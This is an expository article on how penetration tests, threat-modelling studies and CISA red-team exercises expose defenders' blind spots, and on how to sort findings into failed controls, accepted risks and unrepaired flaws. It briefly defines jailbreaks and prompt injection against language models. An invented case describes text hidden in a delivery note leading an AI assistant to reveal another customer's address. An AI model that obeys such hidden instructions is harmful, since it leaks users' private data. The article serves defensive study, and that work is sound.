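# What red-teaming and penetration testing show about defenders' blind spots

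## What counts as a blind spot, and how a test can reveal one

In penetration testing and red-teaming, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Companies and governments use these methods on computer networks, and AI developers use their own versions on language models. Testers often get in, but it is harder to tell what this shows about the people who built the defence. They may never have thought of that way in, may have built a guard against it that failed, or may have known about the hole for a year and never closed it.

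A way into a system is a blind spot only if its defenders had not thought of it. Finding one gives them reason to look for other attacks they have not imagined, whereas a team that left a patch uninstalled knows exactly what to fix.

### The threat model

A threat model is the defenders' account, written or unwritten, of who may attack, what those attackers want, what they can do and which routes they could take. NIST, the US standards agency, classes building one as a form of risk assessment in its glossary entry *threat modeling*. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduced the process to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough.

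STRIDE is the usual example of a threat modeling method. It began as a 1999 Microsoft memo, Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products*, and universities still teach it. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, sets out the steps. The team draws a diagram of the system's users, programs, data stores and the data flows between them, and writes down its assumptions, for instance that users must log in. Then it checks each element against six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An attacker can impersonate a customer, and a customer can deny having placed an order, while a server program is open to all six. The team uses checklists of known threats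 to find concrete cases and keeps those that its assumptions leave possible.

The team bases its design on the resulting list. In the example from Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), a team that finds an information-disclosure threat responds with access control or encryption. A route missing from the list is protected only by luck or by a general precaution that happens to cover it. A route can be missing because the diagram omits part of the system, or because the team ruled it out on an assumption that later proved false. A checklist of known threats also omits kinds of attack that nobody has yet described. And people miss threats that are on the checklist. The 57 master's students whom Scandariato and colleagues studied overlooked many threats.

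Most threat models come from the people building the system. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. A typical session included the developers, the product owner and an architect, with someone from the security team to guide them. Incident responders, who know which attacks are happening, rarely had time to attend. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or when the group had covered every element of the system diagram. Either way, the group would miss any threat that nobody in the room could think of. Teams seldom revisited the model, although the interviewees agreed that they should.

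More effort does not clearly remove blind spots. In *Threat modeling* (2020), Yskout, Heyman and colleagues looked at 20 projects by the Belgian consultancy Toreon. Each project involved about ten participants and took an average of about 69 hours of expert time. Participants still tended to overlook details or parts of the system during the sessions, which is one reason an expert reviewed the model alone afterwards.

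### Who attacks, and on what terms

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined system. The owner usually hires specialists for a few days or weeks and receives a list of the weaknesses they could exploit. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* notes that testers typically work "under specific constraints". Those constraints determine much of what they can find.

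A red-team exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack and respond to it. It tends to run longer, and the testers, within agreed rules of engagement, imitate a real adversary pursuing an aim such as stopping production. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the copy at myctrl.tools, allows for attacks on people by email, by phone or by looking over someone's shoulder, as well as attacks on technology.

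A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. The owner does not choose the attackers. Published rules give them permission and define which systems they may test, normally with no end date, and they decide where to look.

AI red-teaming is organised testing, often in the weeks before release, in which staff, contractors or invited experts try to make a model do what its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single input that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the system against its user's intent.

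Testers usually score AI defences by attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which the attack works at least once. The two are easy to confuse and can differ widely. An attack that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a rate of 10% by attempts, but with ten independent tries at each forbidden request, it will succeed on about 65% of the requests. Results also depend on whether testers use a static test set, which is a fixed list of known attacks, or an adaptive attack, which someone has designed or adjusted to beat that particular defence. A defence can do well on a static test set simply because its builders had already seen the attacks.

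### Sorting what a test finds

Findings from any of these tests fall into four kinds. A blind spot is an unmodelled route, meaning one that appears nowhere in the defenders' threat model. A failed control is a guard that did not work on a route the defenders foresaw. An accepted risk is a route they foresaw but chose not to guard or ruled out of scope. An unrepaired flaw is a weakness that the defenders or the public already knew about but that has not been fixed.

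Accepting a risk can be sensible. In *Principles for Building Secure Systems*, Wagner gives the example of a $10,000 firewall protecting $1,000 worth of trade secrets. Kohnfelder and Garg told Microsoft's teams that they could often reasonably leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed if they identified the threats and gave their reasons.

The table sorts the results of a test at Harrow Parcels, an invented delivery company. All eight findings are invented too.

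| What the testers managed | What lay behind it | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| A caller talked the help desk into resetting an employee's password | The rules required a call back to the employee; the clerk skipped it | Failed control |
| They broke into a file server through a hole in its software | The software's maker had published a fix eight months earlier | Unrepaired flaw |
| Text hidden in a delivery note made the AI assistant reveal another customer's address | The threat model was older than the assistant, and nobody had considered what the assistant reads | Unmodelled route |
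| They logged in with a former contractor's account | Last year's audit had listed the account for closure | Unrepaired flaw |
| They copied thousands of customer records overnight | The monitoring software raised an alert, which went to a mailbox nobody checks | Failed control |
| They found real customer data on an abandoned trial website | The site was on no diagram, and no current employee knew of it | Unmodelled route |
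| They came in through the network link to a supplier | The team had discussed the link and put it out of scope | Accepted risk |
| They opened an administrator account with its factory password | The problem had been on the repair list since spring | Unrepaired flaw |

All eight attacks worked, but only two exposed a blind spot. (Both the company and this proportion are invented.) The headline "testers breached Harrow in eight ways" would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about what Harrow's defenders had failed to imagine. Eight is also not the only defensible count, because a real intruder might have gone from the help desk to the file server to the customer records, and many reports would count that as one successful attack.

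The sorting needs two conventions. The first is that a blind spot belongs to a particular set of defenders. Security people everywhere know that AI assistants can follow hidden instructions, but this general awareness is not a published flaw in a particular product, and it did not put the delivery-note route into Harrow's threat model. The attack therefore does not count as a known weakness. The second convention is that a route counts as foreseen only if the threat model contains it at the level of detail at which the team chose its guards. "Information disclosure" is a STRIDE category that covers the delivery note, the trial website and nearly everything else, so if a category heading were enough, no team that had heard of STRIDE could ever have a blind spot.

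### Every route against one route

Michael Howard and David LeBlanc state this principle in their Microsoft manual *Writing Secure Code*: "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point" (quoted by the blogger cldellow, 2007).

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example in which a defender finds far more bugs than an attacker but probably misses the one the attacker finds. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker working 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours of testing a year has a discovery rate (new flaws per unit of time, effort or money) ten thousand times higher. The chance of finding any particular bug within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the billion-hour average, so the defender has about a 1%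 chance of finding the attacker's bug in a year. Anderson's paper gives 10%, with 100,000 bugs found in the year, but the stated inputs give 1% and about 10,000, which strengthens the argument. The defender would need roughly 700 million hours of testing to have an even chance of finding that bug.

Anderson's arithmetic concerns missed instances, whereas a blind spot is a missed route of attack. A defender may know that programs of this sort contain memory errors and still not find the one the attacker found. Anderson also mentions ways around the problem, including a single fix, such as a better compiler, that removes a whole family of bugs. Cohen (2003), in a review of *Writing Secure Code*, made a similar point against another of the book's principles, that defenders can defend only against known attacks. Cohen thought this principle showed the lack of a proper basis for design, and traced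 the apparently separate problems in several chapters to one failure to keep data apart from the instructions that control a program. Fixing a fault at that level also closes routes that nobody had listed.

The other reply is that getting in once is rarely the attacker's goal. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that internal barriers force attackers to chain several flaws together, and that monitoring reverses the slogan by requiring the attacker to be perfect, since one mistake can raise the alarm. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin developed this argument in detail for the defence contractor Lockheed Martin in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divide an intrusion into seven stages, which begin with researching the target, include delivering the malicious file and installing a foothold, and end with stealing the data. The attacker must complete all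 seven, so defenders can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

Their example is three attempts by one group over seven months. In the first, the defenders blocked the delivery and in doing so discovered that the file carried a zero-day, which is a flaw that an attacker exploits before the software's maker has a fix. They had no protection against it. The group came back with the same zero-day and a new means of delivery that got past the earlier defences, but a defence at another stage stopped the attack. A team can therefore lack protection at one stage and still stop an attack, and Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage.

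That seems too strong. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, the attempts that beat one layer may well beat the others, and closer to one in ten gets through. Layers protect against a blind spot only where their designers did not share it. Gaynor concedes a similar point, that the economic view of security depends on an accurate threat model and a team that has planned for amateurs will fare badly against a military intelligence service. Gaynor adds that developers tend to overrate how hard their protections are to bypass, and wants red teams to measure the difficulty.

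Cheap automated search may also be shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the makers of the Firefox browser released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that they had found with an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concedes that attackers have had the advantage because they "only need to find one chink in the armor", but argues that defenders can win once finding flaws costs little. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, provided that defenders can also write the patches and get them to users quickly. Otherwise the flaws are found but not repaired. Mozilla's engineers also reported that they had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The problem therefore seems to have been more a shortage of searching hours, as in Anderson's arithmetic,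 than a failure to imagine how a browser might be attacked.

### Evidence that a route was unmodelled

The best evidence would be a written threat model, dated before the test, that omits the route. Even this can mislead, because teams don't write everything down. Verreydt and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who expected that under compliance rules people "will just not write stuff down anymore". An omission is the strongest evidence when the team followed Kohnfelder and Garg's advice and recorded the threats it had decided not to address, because a route missing from that record too was probably never discussed.

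If no document shows whether the defenders had thought of the weakness, they can still say so themselves. Only they know, but they are speaking after the event, and "nobody could have foreseen this" is more comfortable to say than "it was on the repair list". A third clue is a missing guard at the point where the attack came in. This is weak evidence on its own, because a team may leave a gap on purpose, as Harrow's did with its supplier link.

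Published reports seldom contain any of this. Yskout and colleagues note that few industrial case studies of threat modelling exist, and a company has an obvious reason not to publish which attacks it has and has not prepared for. The public usually sees a list of weaknesses, perhaps with a severity rating and a recommended fix. Without knowing what the defenders had prepared for, readers can treat the number of separate findings only as an upper limit on the blind spots the test exposed, and the testers may have missed any number of others.

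## Experiments on what analysts and testers miss

Unlike readers of a published test report, experimenters can find out what the analysts thought of. They collect the analysts' written lists and compare them with one another, or with a list of everything the experimenters believe was there to find. The experiments are usually somewhat less realistic than real tests. Many of the participants have been students, and most of the experiments involve a single system.

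### Listing threats

Over three years, Scandariato and colleagues had master's students apply STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist method, to the design of an online publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, which was more training than Microsoft's practitioners usually received. They then had about ten days to finish at home, and the average team spent 25 hours on the task. Project work counted for about half their grade, so they had a reason to try.

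The researchers scored each team's list for precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed threats that were correct, and recall is the share of the threats actually present that the team listed.

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The average list held 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and left out 39. The average recall overstates how most teams did, because two teams raised it. One found 53 threats and missed 2, and the other found 38 and missed 22. The other eight all had a recall below 0.4, and the median for the ten was about 0.26. The team that missed only 2 threats also listed the most wrong ones, 15, so it may have been more willing to write things down. Longer hours do not seem to explain its success, since the researchers found no link between time spent and the number of correct threats. With only ten teams, though, they could easily have missed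 a modest link.

These figures depend on what the researchers counted as a miss. STRIDE's checklists form a catalogue of 12 "threat trees", each of which branches from a general threat, such as tampering with data in transit, into more specific ones. Two of the researchers went through the catalogue and agreed which of the most specific threats applied to the publishing system, assuming it had no login system, logs or encryption. They counted an applicable threat as missed only if a team gave no example of it anywhere in the system. Students who noticed that someone could eavesdrop on one data flow, for instance, did not have to repeat the point for every other flow. This standard was lenient, since a list of every threat to every element of the diagram would have had 214 entries on average, while the researchers based recall on about 60.

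The students had the same catalogue in front of them as they worked, so the 0.36 measures how thoroughly they went through a list of known threats and recognised which ones applied. A threat had to match a catalogue entry to be scored as correct. If the catalogue omitted a route, teams that overlooked it were not marked as missing anything, and under a strict reading of the rule, a team that found it would have lost precision. Teams probably lost precision this way rarely, if at all. When the researchers examined the wrong answers in repudiation, the worst category, they mostly found vague or unrealistic threats and threats that the stated assumptions had ruled out. But the experiment did not measure how well the students could imagine attacks that nobody had described, and their recall against every route a real attacker might use was presumably even lower.

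The threats that a team missed are still its blind spots, even though a textbook describes them. But the students do not seem to have shared a particular gap in knowledge. In the two categories with the most misses, information disclosure and denial of service, the researchers looked for threats that the teams regularly forgot and found none. They had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the teams. The trees for those two categories lead to 16 and 20 specific threats, and for denial of service the teams missed nearly three times as many as they found.

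The students also did not seem to realise how much they had left out. In a questionnaire, they rated the first two steps of the method as easy and the other two, including finding the threats, as of normal difficulty. Conversations at the final exams also suggested that they thought they had done better than they had. This is partly the researchers' inference, because the questionnaire did not ask directly how complete the students believed their lists to be. Teams whose members rated the threat-finding step as harder tended to find more correct threats, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which supports the inference. The practitioners in Dutch organisations often ended their sessions when nobody could think of another threat. The students' results suggest that a team can reach that point and feel finished while still missing most of the threats.

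In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had already added login and permission controls. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, compared with 14 before, and each team spent about 74 hours. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. The small drop means little, because there were only four teams and one researcher marked the reports instead of two. But recall can evidently be low even when a system already has some security.

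The third year's results also give some idea of what STRIDE adds. Before using it, the teams had to write security requirements covering who could log in and what each user could do. All four neglected the login requirements and assumed that some kind of login existed. They also did not consider that a faulty feature might let someone bypass the permission rules. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. Several of these ideas depend on seeing the login as something to attack. There was no control group, and the teams had by then spent much longer thinking about the system, so STRIDE may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a recall of a third does not show that the method failed, because the students might have found far fewer threats without it.

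Changing the details of the method may not help much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. Some examined each element of the diagram in turn, and others examined each interaction between elements. The researchers found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour, but they could not show that the variants were equivalent. They did not compare recall, the measure that bears on blind spots, although the original experiment had found a significant difference in it.

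### Professionals at work

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, studied experts instead of students. They gave the same task to two teams from the automotive industry, one of three people and one of four, including a trainee. The system was an app that lets a driver or technician update the software in a vehicle's control units. Each team had two three-hour sessions, a limit the researchers chose to match the time pressure of real projects.

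One team found 12 correct threats and the other found 13, but only 6 were on both lists. Each team therefore missed about a third of the 19 different threats they found between them. Nobody had a complete list of threats to check against, so the teams' true recall may have been much lower.

The teams used different methods, which accounts for some of this. One used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used a variant that begins with the assets whose loss would matter most and deliberately skips less important parts of the system. The second team found eight high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found four of those eight and no other high-priority ones, although its members were experienced and the kind of system was familiar to them. It also finished about an hour early. Neither team listed a threat that was wrong, but the researchers could not give the STRIDE team credit for 15 of its 27 entries,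 such as "The phone can be hacked," because it had not worked out how the attack would happen.

The researchers also recorded the sessions, so they could see why a threat was missing from a list. The STRIDE team listed six threats that the other team did not. Three were in places that the other team's method had told it to skip. The other team had discussed the remaining three and decided that the attacks were not feasible, so those three were not blind spots, although the team may have judged the risk badly. The STRIDE team, by contrast, could not think of an attack in some places where the other team found a serious threat, and in one case it wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem." It had considered the category without thinking of the specific attack, which does leave a blind spot. Anyone comparing only the final lists would have counted all of these as missed threats.

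Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two teams, they could not separate the effect of the method from that of the participants' personalities. The overlap is weaker evidence than the students' scores in that it gives no recall figure, but stronger in that it does not depend on a catalogue, so a threat could count even if no textbook contained it.

The best evidence that threat modelling can help a working organisation comes from *The Battle for New York*. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. The 25 staff members who completed the study had on average nearly 15 years of experience in information technology and security, but none had ever applied a threat modelling method. They learned one called Center of Gravity, which originated in nineteenth-century military strategy.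 The analyst identifies the asset on which everything else depends, lists what it needs to work, asks what could take each of those things away, and works out who could exploit the weakness and how to stop them. Each participant had an hour-long class and an hour-long individual session, and took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan.

Twelve of the 25 said that the exercise had shown them capabilities, requirements or vulnerabilities they had never considered. Four realised that the organisation relied dangerously on personal relationships with other agencies and had no written agreements with them, so a change of staff after an election could weaken the city's defences. An administrator realised the implications of a shared drive and an internal wiki being open to almost everyone. These look like real blind spots, and the staff found them themselves in less than an afternoon.

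The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. They classed 33% as new, 31% as improvements to existing defences and 36% as already sufficiently in place. Cyber Command quickly acted on many of these. It installed 1,331 monitoring sensors in parts of the network where it had little visibility, and over the next 120 days it used them to detect 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical. It also began to require a second proof of identity, in addition to a password, for 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.

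The measures clearly did some good, but the figures do not show how many blind spots the exercise removed. Requiring a second proof of identity is standard advice, and the researchers call many of the recommendations straightforward. They were surprised that an organisation following the applicable compliance standards had not yet adopted those recommendations. In most of these cases the staff probably knew about the attack in general but had not yet put the defence in place. Threat modelling seems to have helped them decide what to do first, and ten participants said it did.

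The study also had no comparison group. The participants were volunteers, about a third of the workforce, and a well-led effort to collect their suggestions might have produced many of the same changes without threat modelling. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats named in them. That is a form of precision, on which the students also scored well, but nobody checked what the plans had left out.

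### Four ways of searching one system

Testers who search a finished system for flaws miss some of them, just as analysts miss threats when they list them for a design. The largest comparison of testers' methods, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), applied four of them to OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

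Static analysis tools scan source code for patterns that suggest a weakness, without running the program. Dynamic tools send many malformed inputs to the running program and monitor its responses. In systematic manual testing, people write test cases in advance and then carry them out. This study used 131 test cases, most of them derived from a public security standard. Exploratory manual testing has no script, so 62 graduate students each spent three hours trying to break the system in whatever way occurred to them, and recorded their work on video. The researchers then checked every result, removed false alarms and merged duplicates.

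| Method | Flaws found | Found by this method only | "More severe" flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 | 165 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 11 | 32 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| All four together | 1,033 | 1,003 | 329 |

About 97% of the flaws were found by only one method. Just one flaw was found by all four, a missing custom error page that caused the system to reveal internal details when something went wrong. An organisation using any single method would have missed at least a fifth of the flaws, and one using only systematic testing would have missed 96%.

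Most of the disagreement is between static analysis and the other three methods, with which it shared a single flaw. A static tool can flag that a program might leave a database connection open under rare conditions, which a person clicking through a patient's record would almost never see. The two kinds of manual testing agreed much more. More than one method found 30 of the flaws. Systematic testing found 26 of these and exploratory testing found 28, so both must have found at least 24, about two-thirds of everything the systematic testers found. The low overall overlap therefore doesn't show that testers hardly ever find the same flaw, or that the pool of undiscovered flaws is vast. Overlap occurred where methods examined the same thing in a similar way, which is one reason to be careful when using it to estimate the number of unseen flaws.

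The agreement went mostly in one direction, however, because the exploratory testers found 157 flaws that no other method caught, even though the systematic testers followed a respected standard on the same application. The 62 exploratory testers followed their own ideas and tried many things that the written test cases did not include. They also spent about 186 hours in total, so their effort may explain the result as much as their freedom does.

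The results from two tools of the same kind could differ just as much. The two static tools found 598 and 235 flaws, with only about 10 in common. One found 58 injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into data that the system will process, and the other found none. A tool's rules in effect list what its makers thought worth looking for, so rerunning the tool will not reveal a kind of flaw that the rules leave out.

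### What counts as one flaw

The methods rank differently when only the more severe flaws are counted. Elder and colleagues classed 89% of the flaws found by exploratory testers as more severe, against 17% of those found by static analysis. The exploratory testers were students who worked without a script and had little security experience at the start of the course, yet they found half of all the more severe flaws. They also found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws.

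These classifications involved a good deal of judgement. The static tools had rated 233 flaws as serious because certain functions accepted kinds of web request that they should have refused, which could let a malicious website act as a logged-in user. The researchers moved all 233 to the less severe group, partly because a dynamic tool had rated a similar flaw as low. They left 100 of the exploratory testers' script-injection flaws in the more severe group because students had found them quickly and attackers could do the same. Both decisions are sensible, but if the researchers had kept the static tools' rating for the 233 flaws, static analysis would have come out well ahead on serious flaws too.

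The total of 233 flaws may also reveal little about the developers' thinking. OpenMRS had no general protection against this kind of attack. The developers may never have considered it, in which case one blind spot led to all 233 flaws, or they may have considered it and postponed the work, in which case they had no blind spot. The study does not establish which, although it mentions that the OpenMRS team was working on better protection. The team clearly considered another group of flaws, error messages that reveal source code, a low priority because anyone can download the source code of an open-source program. The total of 1,033 includes those flaws too, even though they are an accepted risk.

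The total also contains no new kind of attack. The researchers matched the flaws to 56 types from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. As with the threat trees, this partly reflects the procedure, since the static tools and the test cases both started from known types. The exploratory testers had more freedom to find something unusual, but the great majority of the flaws they found were injection flaws, which security specialists have understood for decades.

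### The same comparison, ten years earlier

Elder and colleagues repeated a comparison from *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin and colleagues, 2013). Austin's team used the same four methods on three smaller health-record systems, except that they didn't use the dynamic tool on the one that wasn't a web application. They also concluded that the methods mostly found different flaws.

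*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Austin's 2011 master's thesis, details the overlap for two of those systems, OpenEMR and Tolven. Static analysis found 1,371 genuine flaws. Of these, the exploratory testers had found 5, the systematic testers 6 and the dynamic tool 5. The small overlap cannot be explained only by the methods targeting different types of flaw, because their results also differed within a single type. Static analysis found 989 places where an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The dynamic tool found 214 flaws of that type, none of which were among the 989.

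The way OpenEMR was built may explain this. According to Austin, it sent all its database queries through one function of its own, which did not check its input properly. Nearly all of the static finds of this type, and all of the dynamic ones, were in OpenEMR, and they probably came from this same mistake. The two methods had no locations in common, but if the finds are counted by cause, they had found the same flaw about 1,200 times. Counting by cause comes closer to showing what the developers had failed to consider, and it is more useful to whoever has to make the repair.

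The largest contradiction between the two studies may also come from how they counted flaws. Austin found the dynamic tool by far the most efficient method, with 71 flaws per hour on OpenEMR and 22 on Tolven, while exploratory testing found 0.4 per hour on one and none on the other. On OpenMRS, Elder and colleagues found that exploratory testing was the most efficient, with 2.2 flaws per hour, and the dynamic tools the least, with 0.55. They suspect that the earlier study counted every alert from the tool as a flaw. Their own study had about 34 genuine alerts for each distinct flaw, so this difference alone could change the result greatly. The systems, the tools and the testers' skill also differed, and nobody has separated these effects.

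The two studies reached opposite results on whether testers do better with a plan. On OpenEMR, six people spent 30 hours on exploratory testing and found 12 flaws, while the systematic testers found 63, including all 12. On OpenMRS, the exploratory testers found 185 flaws and the systematic testers found 37. The larger number of students must have helped, but the test plans also had different priorities. In the earlier study, 58 of the 137 test cases concerned logging (whether the system records who did what), and 66 of the 100 flaws that systematic testers found on that study's two systems were logging failures. Only 5 of the 131 test cases for OpenMRS concerned logging, and the systematic testers found 3 such flaws. In both studies, the choice of test cases largely determined what the systematic testers found.

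No method caught everything. In Tolven, all four missed several flaws that two students found when they analysed the system for a university course. One flaw allowed an attacker to disable the system through the form for editing a patient's personal details. Another let an attacker plant a malicious script in any of five fields used to create lists, such as a patient's allergies. Both flaws were of well-known types. Austin had spent 15 hours on exploratory testing of the same system without finding anything. The students had combined several tools with manual testing, and Austin suggests that the results of one method can show a tester where to look with the next.

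Manual code review also misses flaws. When 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, none of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. In another code-review experiment, many developers who had overlooked a flaw identified it once they were warned it was there. They evidently knew enough to recognise the problem but had not been looking for it. Another 60 could not find it even after the warning, so a reminder to look harder would not have helped them.

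## Red-team exercises against working organisations

A red team attacks an organisation during its ordinary work, and most of the staff do not know that the attack is an exercise. In the experiments, by contrast, nobody was trying to stop the people who looked for flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises, and three of its advisories, from February 2023, July 2024 and November 2024, describe them in enough detail to classify the failures.

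At each organisation a few insiders, whom CISA calls trusted agents, knew about the exercise and could step in. The red team first tried to get in and stay hidden. Later it made itself conspicuous on purpose, to find out what would provoke a response.

### A mature organisation that noticed little

The first exercise took three months in 2022. A large critical infrastructure operator with sites across the United States had requested it, and CISA (2023) considered the operator's security mature. The team examined more than three million internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it sent deceptive emails to seven employees and gained access through two of them.

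The team then took over a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole network, and eventually controlled every workstation connected to the organisation's device-management software. It reached workstations connected to the two sensitive business systems that the trusted agents had set as targets, but not the systems themselves. One system required a second proof of identity that the team could not supply. The team had a plan for reaching the other, which CISA thought viable, but ran out of time. The identity check stopped the team late in the intrusion, which fits the argument by Hutchins and colleagues that defenders need to stop an intrusion at only one stage. The other system escaped partly by luck, since a longer exercise might have ended differently.

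The defenders gave no sign of noticing any of this. CISA lists ten kinds of activity that could have given the team away, including its use of forged login credentials and unusual traffic leaving the network. The team then staged 13 events that it expected the defenders to catch, and ten drew no reported reaction. The team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, locked several administrators out of their accounts and created a new account with control over the whole network, apparently without anyone responding.

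The organisation responded to the other three events. The team was interrupted while collecting information about the network's users and computers, and the organisation isolated the machine and sent it for forensic examination. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA's summary is harsher than its table, because CISA states there that the organisation did not detect the team even when the team tried to trigger a response.

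Most of these failures involved controls the organisation already had. Its intrusion detection, protective software and network logs mostly did not raise the alarm. Some other controls were largely ineffective in practice. Staff had smart cards for logging in, but a significant share of accounts did not require them, and the team used those accounts to move through the network. The organisation apparently required password changes every 60 days, and the team watched one user comply by changing the last character.

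CISA also found that one site had gone more than ten years without changing the password of the account that underpins its whole login system, although Microsoft publishes guidance on how to change it.

The device-management software is harder to classify. The organisation had put its sensitive systems on separate networks and given their administrators workstations with local firewalls. But whoever controlled the management software could also control those workstations, and nobody was monitoring it for misuse. CISA does not report whether the designers overlooked this route, which would make it a blind spot, or knew about it and trusted the software to be secure.

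The organisation's own testing may help to explain why its perimeter was strong but its monitoring was weak. It ran regular penetration tests and hardened the network in response, which CISA credits for the lack of easy entry points. The team also failed to crack any of the passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use. The organisation had evidently learned less from its earlier tests about recognising an intruder who was already inside.

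### Five months in a federal agency

The defenders had no warning of the second exercise, which lasted about eight months in 2023. According to CISA, the agency's security operations centre did not appear to be investigating the intrusion during the first five months. The centre's staff learned of the exercise when the red team told them, and the team worked openly with the agency's staff for the last three months.

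By then the team had taken over two networks, one running Solaris and one running Windows. It had also confirmed that it could get into some of the agency's most critical servers, and had used the agency's trusted connections to break into a machine at another federal organisation.

The red team entered the Solaris network through a web server with a published vulnerability that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the vulnerability, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. The agency also did not thoroughly examine the affected servers. CISA believes a thorough examination should have led it to discover the intrusion.

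An employee opened a deceptive email, which let the team into the Windows network. The team found a former employee's file, still on a shared drive, that contained the passwords of several powerful accounts. At least two of those passwords were more than eight years old.

Both software and staff at the agency detected signs of the intrusion. Protective software caught several of the red team's tools, including the one in that first email, but the defenders did not always check its alerts in their daily work. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange activity on the Solaris servers, while the red team watched them and moved its tools elsewhere. The administrators worked separately from the security operations centre, which never heard about their investigation, and the agency's incident report left it out. A count of what the defenders detected would therefore depend on whether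 it included these administrators.

Alerts that nobody reads are a failed control. The agency's monitoring of the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses, was probably another. The agency's defenders knew that intruders can use DNS to communicate with the outside, but they did not monitor this traffic because they wrongly believed their parent organisation did.

The way the agency's analysts investigated is better evidence of a blind spot. They used the dates on files to work out when the intruders had arrived, without considering, CISA reports, that an intruder might have altered those dates. The red team had altered them, and the analysts got the timeline wrong. This is the only one of the advisory's 16 findings in which CISA says outright that the defenders had not considered a possibility.

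The agency had its own red team, and its defenders were used to catching people who worked the way that team did. When CISA's team arrived with different tools, it got past nearly all of their detection rules. After discovering one of the CISA team's programs, the defenders wrote a rule that uncovered several similar programs but missed all six of the other families of tools in use. This case is on the border between a failed control and a blind spot. The rules failed because the defenders had modelled a particular intruder, the one they met in every exercise. Regular testing by the same people can apparently narrow a threat model in this way.

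### A way in left by an earlier test

The third organisation, another operator of critical infrastructure, also asked for its exercise, which lasted about three months. The red team first sent deceptive emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but protective software that the team had not known about stopped both. The software also raised an alert, which nobody read.

The team then found a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets whoever finds it run commands there. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the organisation's security staff had earlier warned management that the server's software was outdated and insecure, and management had accepted the risk. The security staff then set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them. One participant used the outdated software to break in, and probably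 left the web shell behind. The break-in changed management's mind, and the security staff put a filter in front of the server to block attacks, but they left it in monitoring mode, so it blocked nothing.

The outdated software was therefore an accepted risk until the participant broke in, and after that a known flaw that the organisation tried but failed to guard against. The web shell was a blind spot throughout, since the trusted agents established that the defenders did not know it was there. Replacing the old software would not necessarily have removed the web shell. A security test had created a route that the defenders then failed to include in their threat model.

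The red team considered the flaw and the web shell too dangerous to leave in place and formally reported both, which told the defenders where to start looking. The defenders took the website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they worked out that someone had used it to reach the internal network, and declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed the team from machine after machine until it had access to only four. They found the team on one important management server because a login key was being used at unusual times and for unusually long periods. In a real attack they would have had to shut that server down, which would have interrupted hundreds of other systems.

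The defenders did much worse on the Windows network. The team took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in, and the defenders missed most of what it did there. The team also stayed on some old machines for the whole exercise because those machines had no protective software. It reached six sensitive systems through the management server, as well as several administrators' workstations and a screen for monitoring industrial equipment. It did not find a way to the network the equipment ran on.

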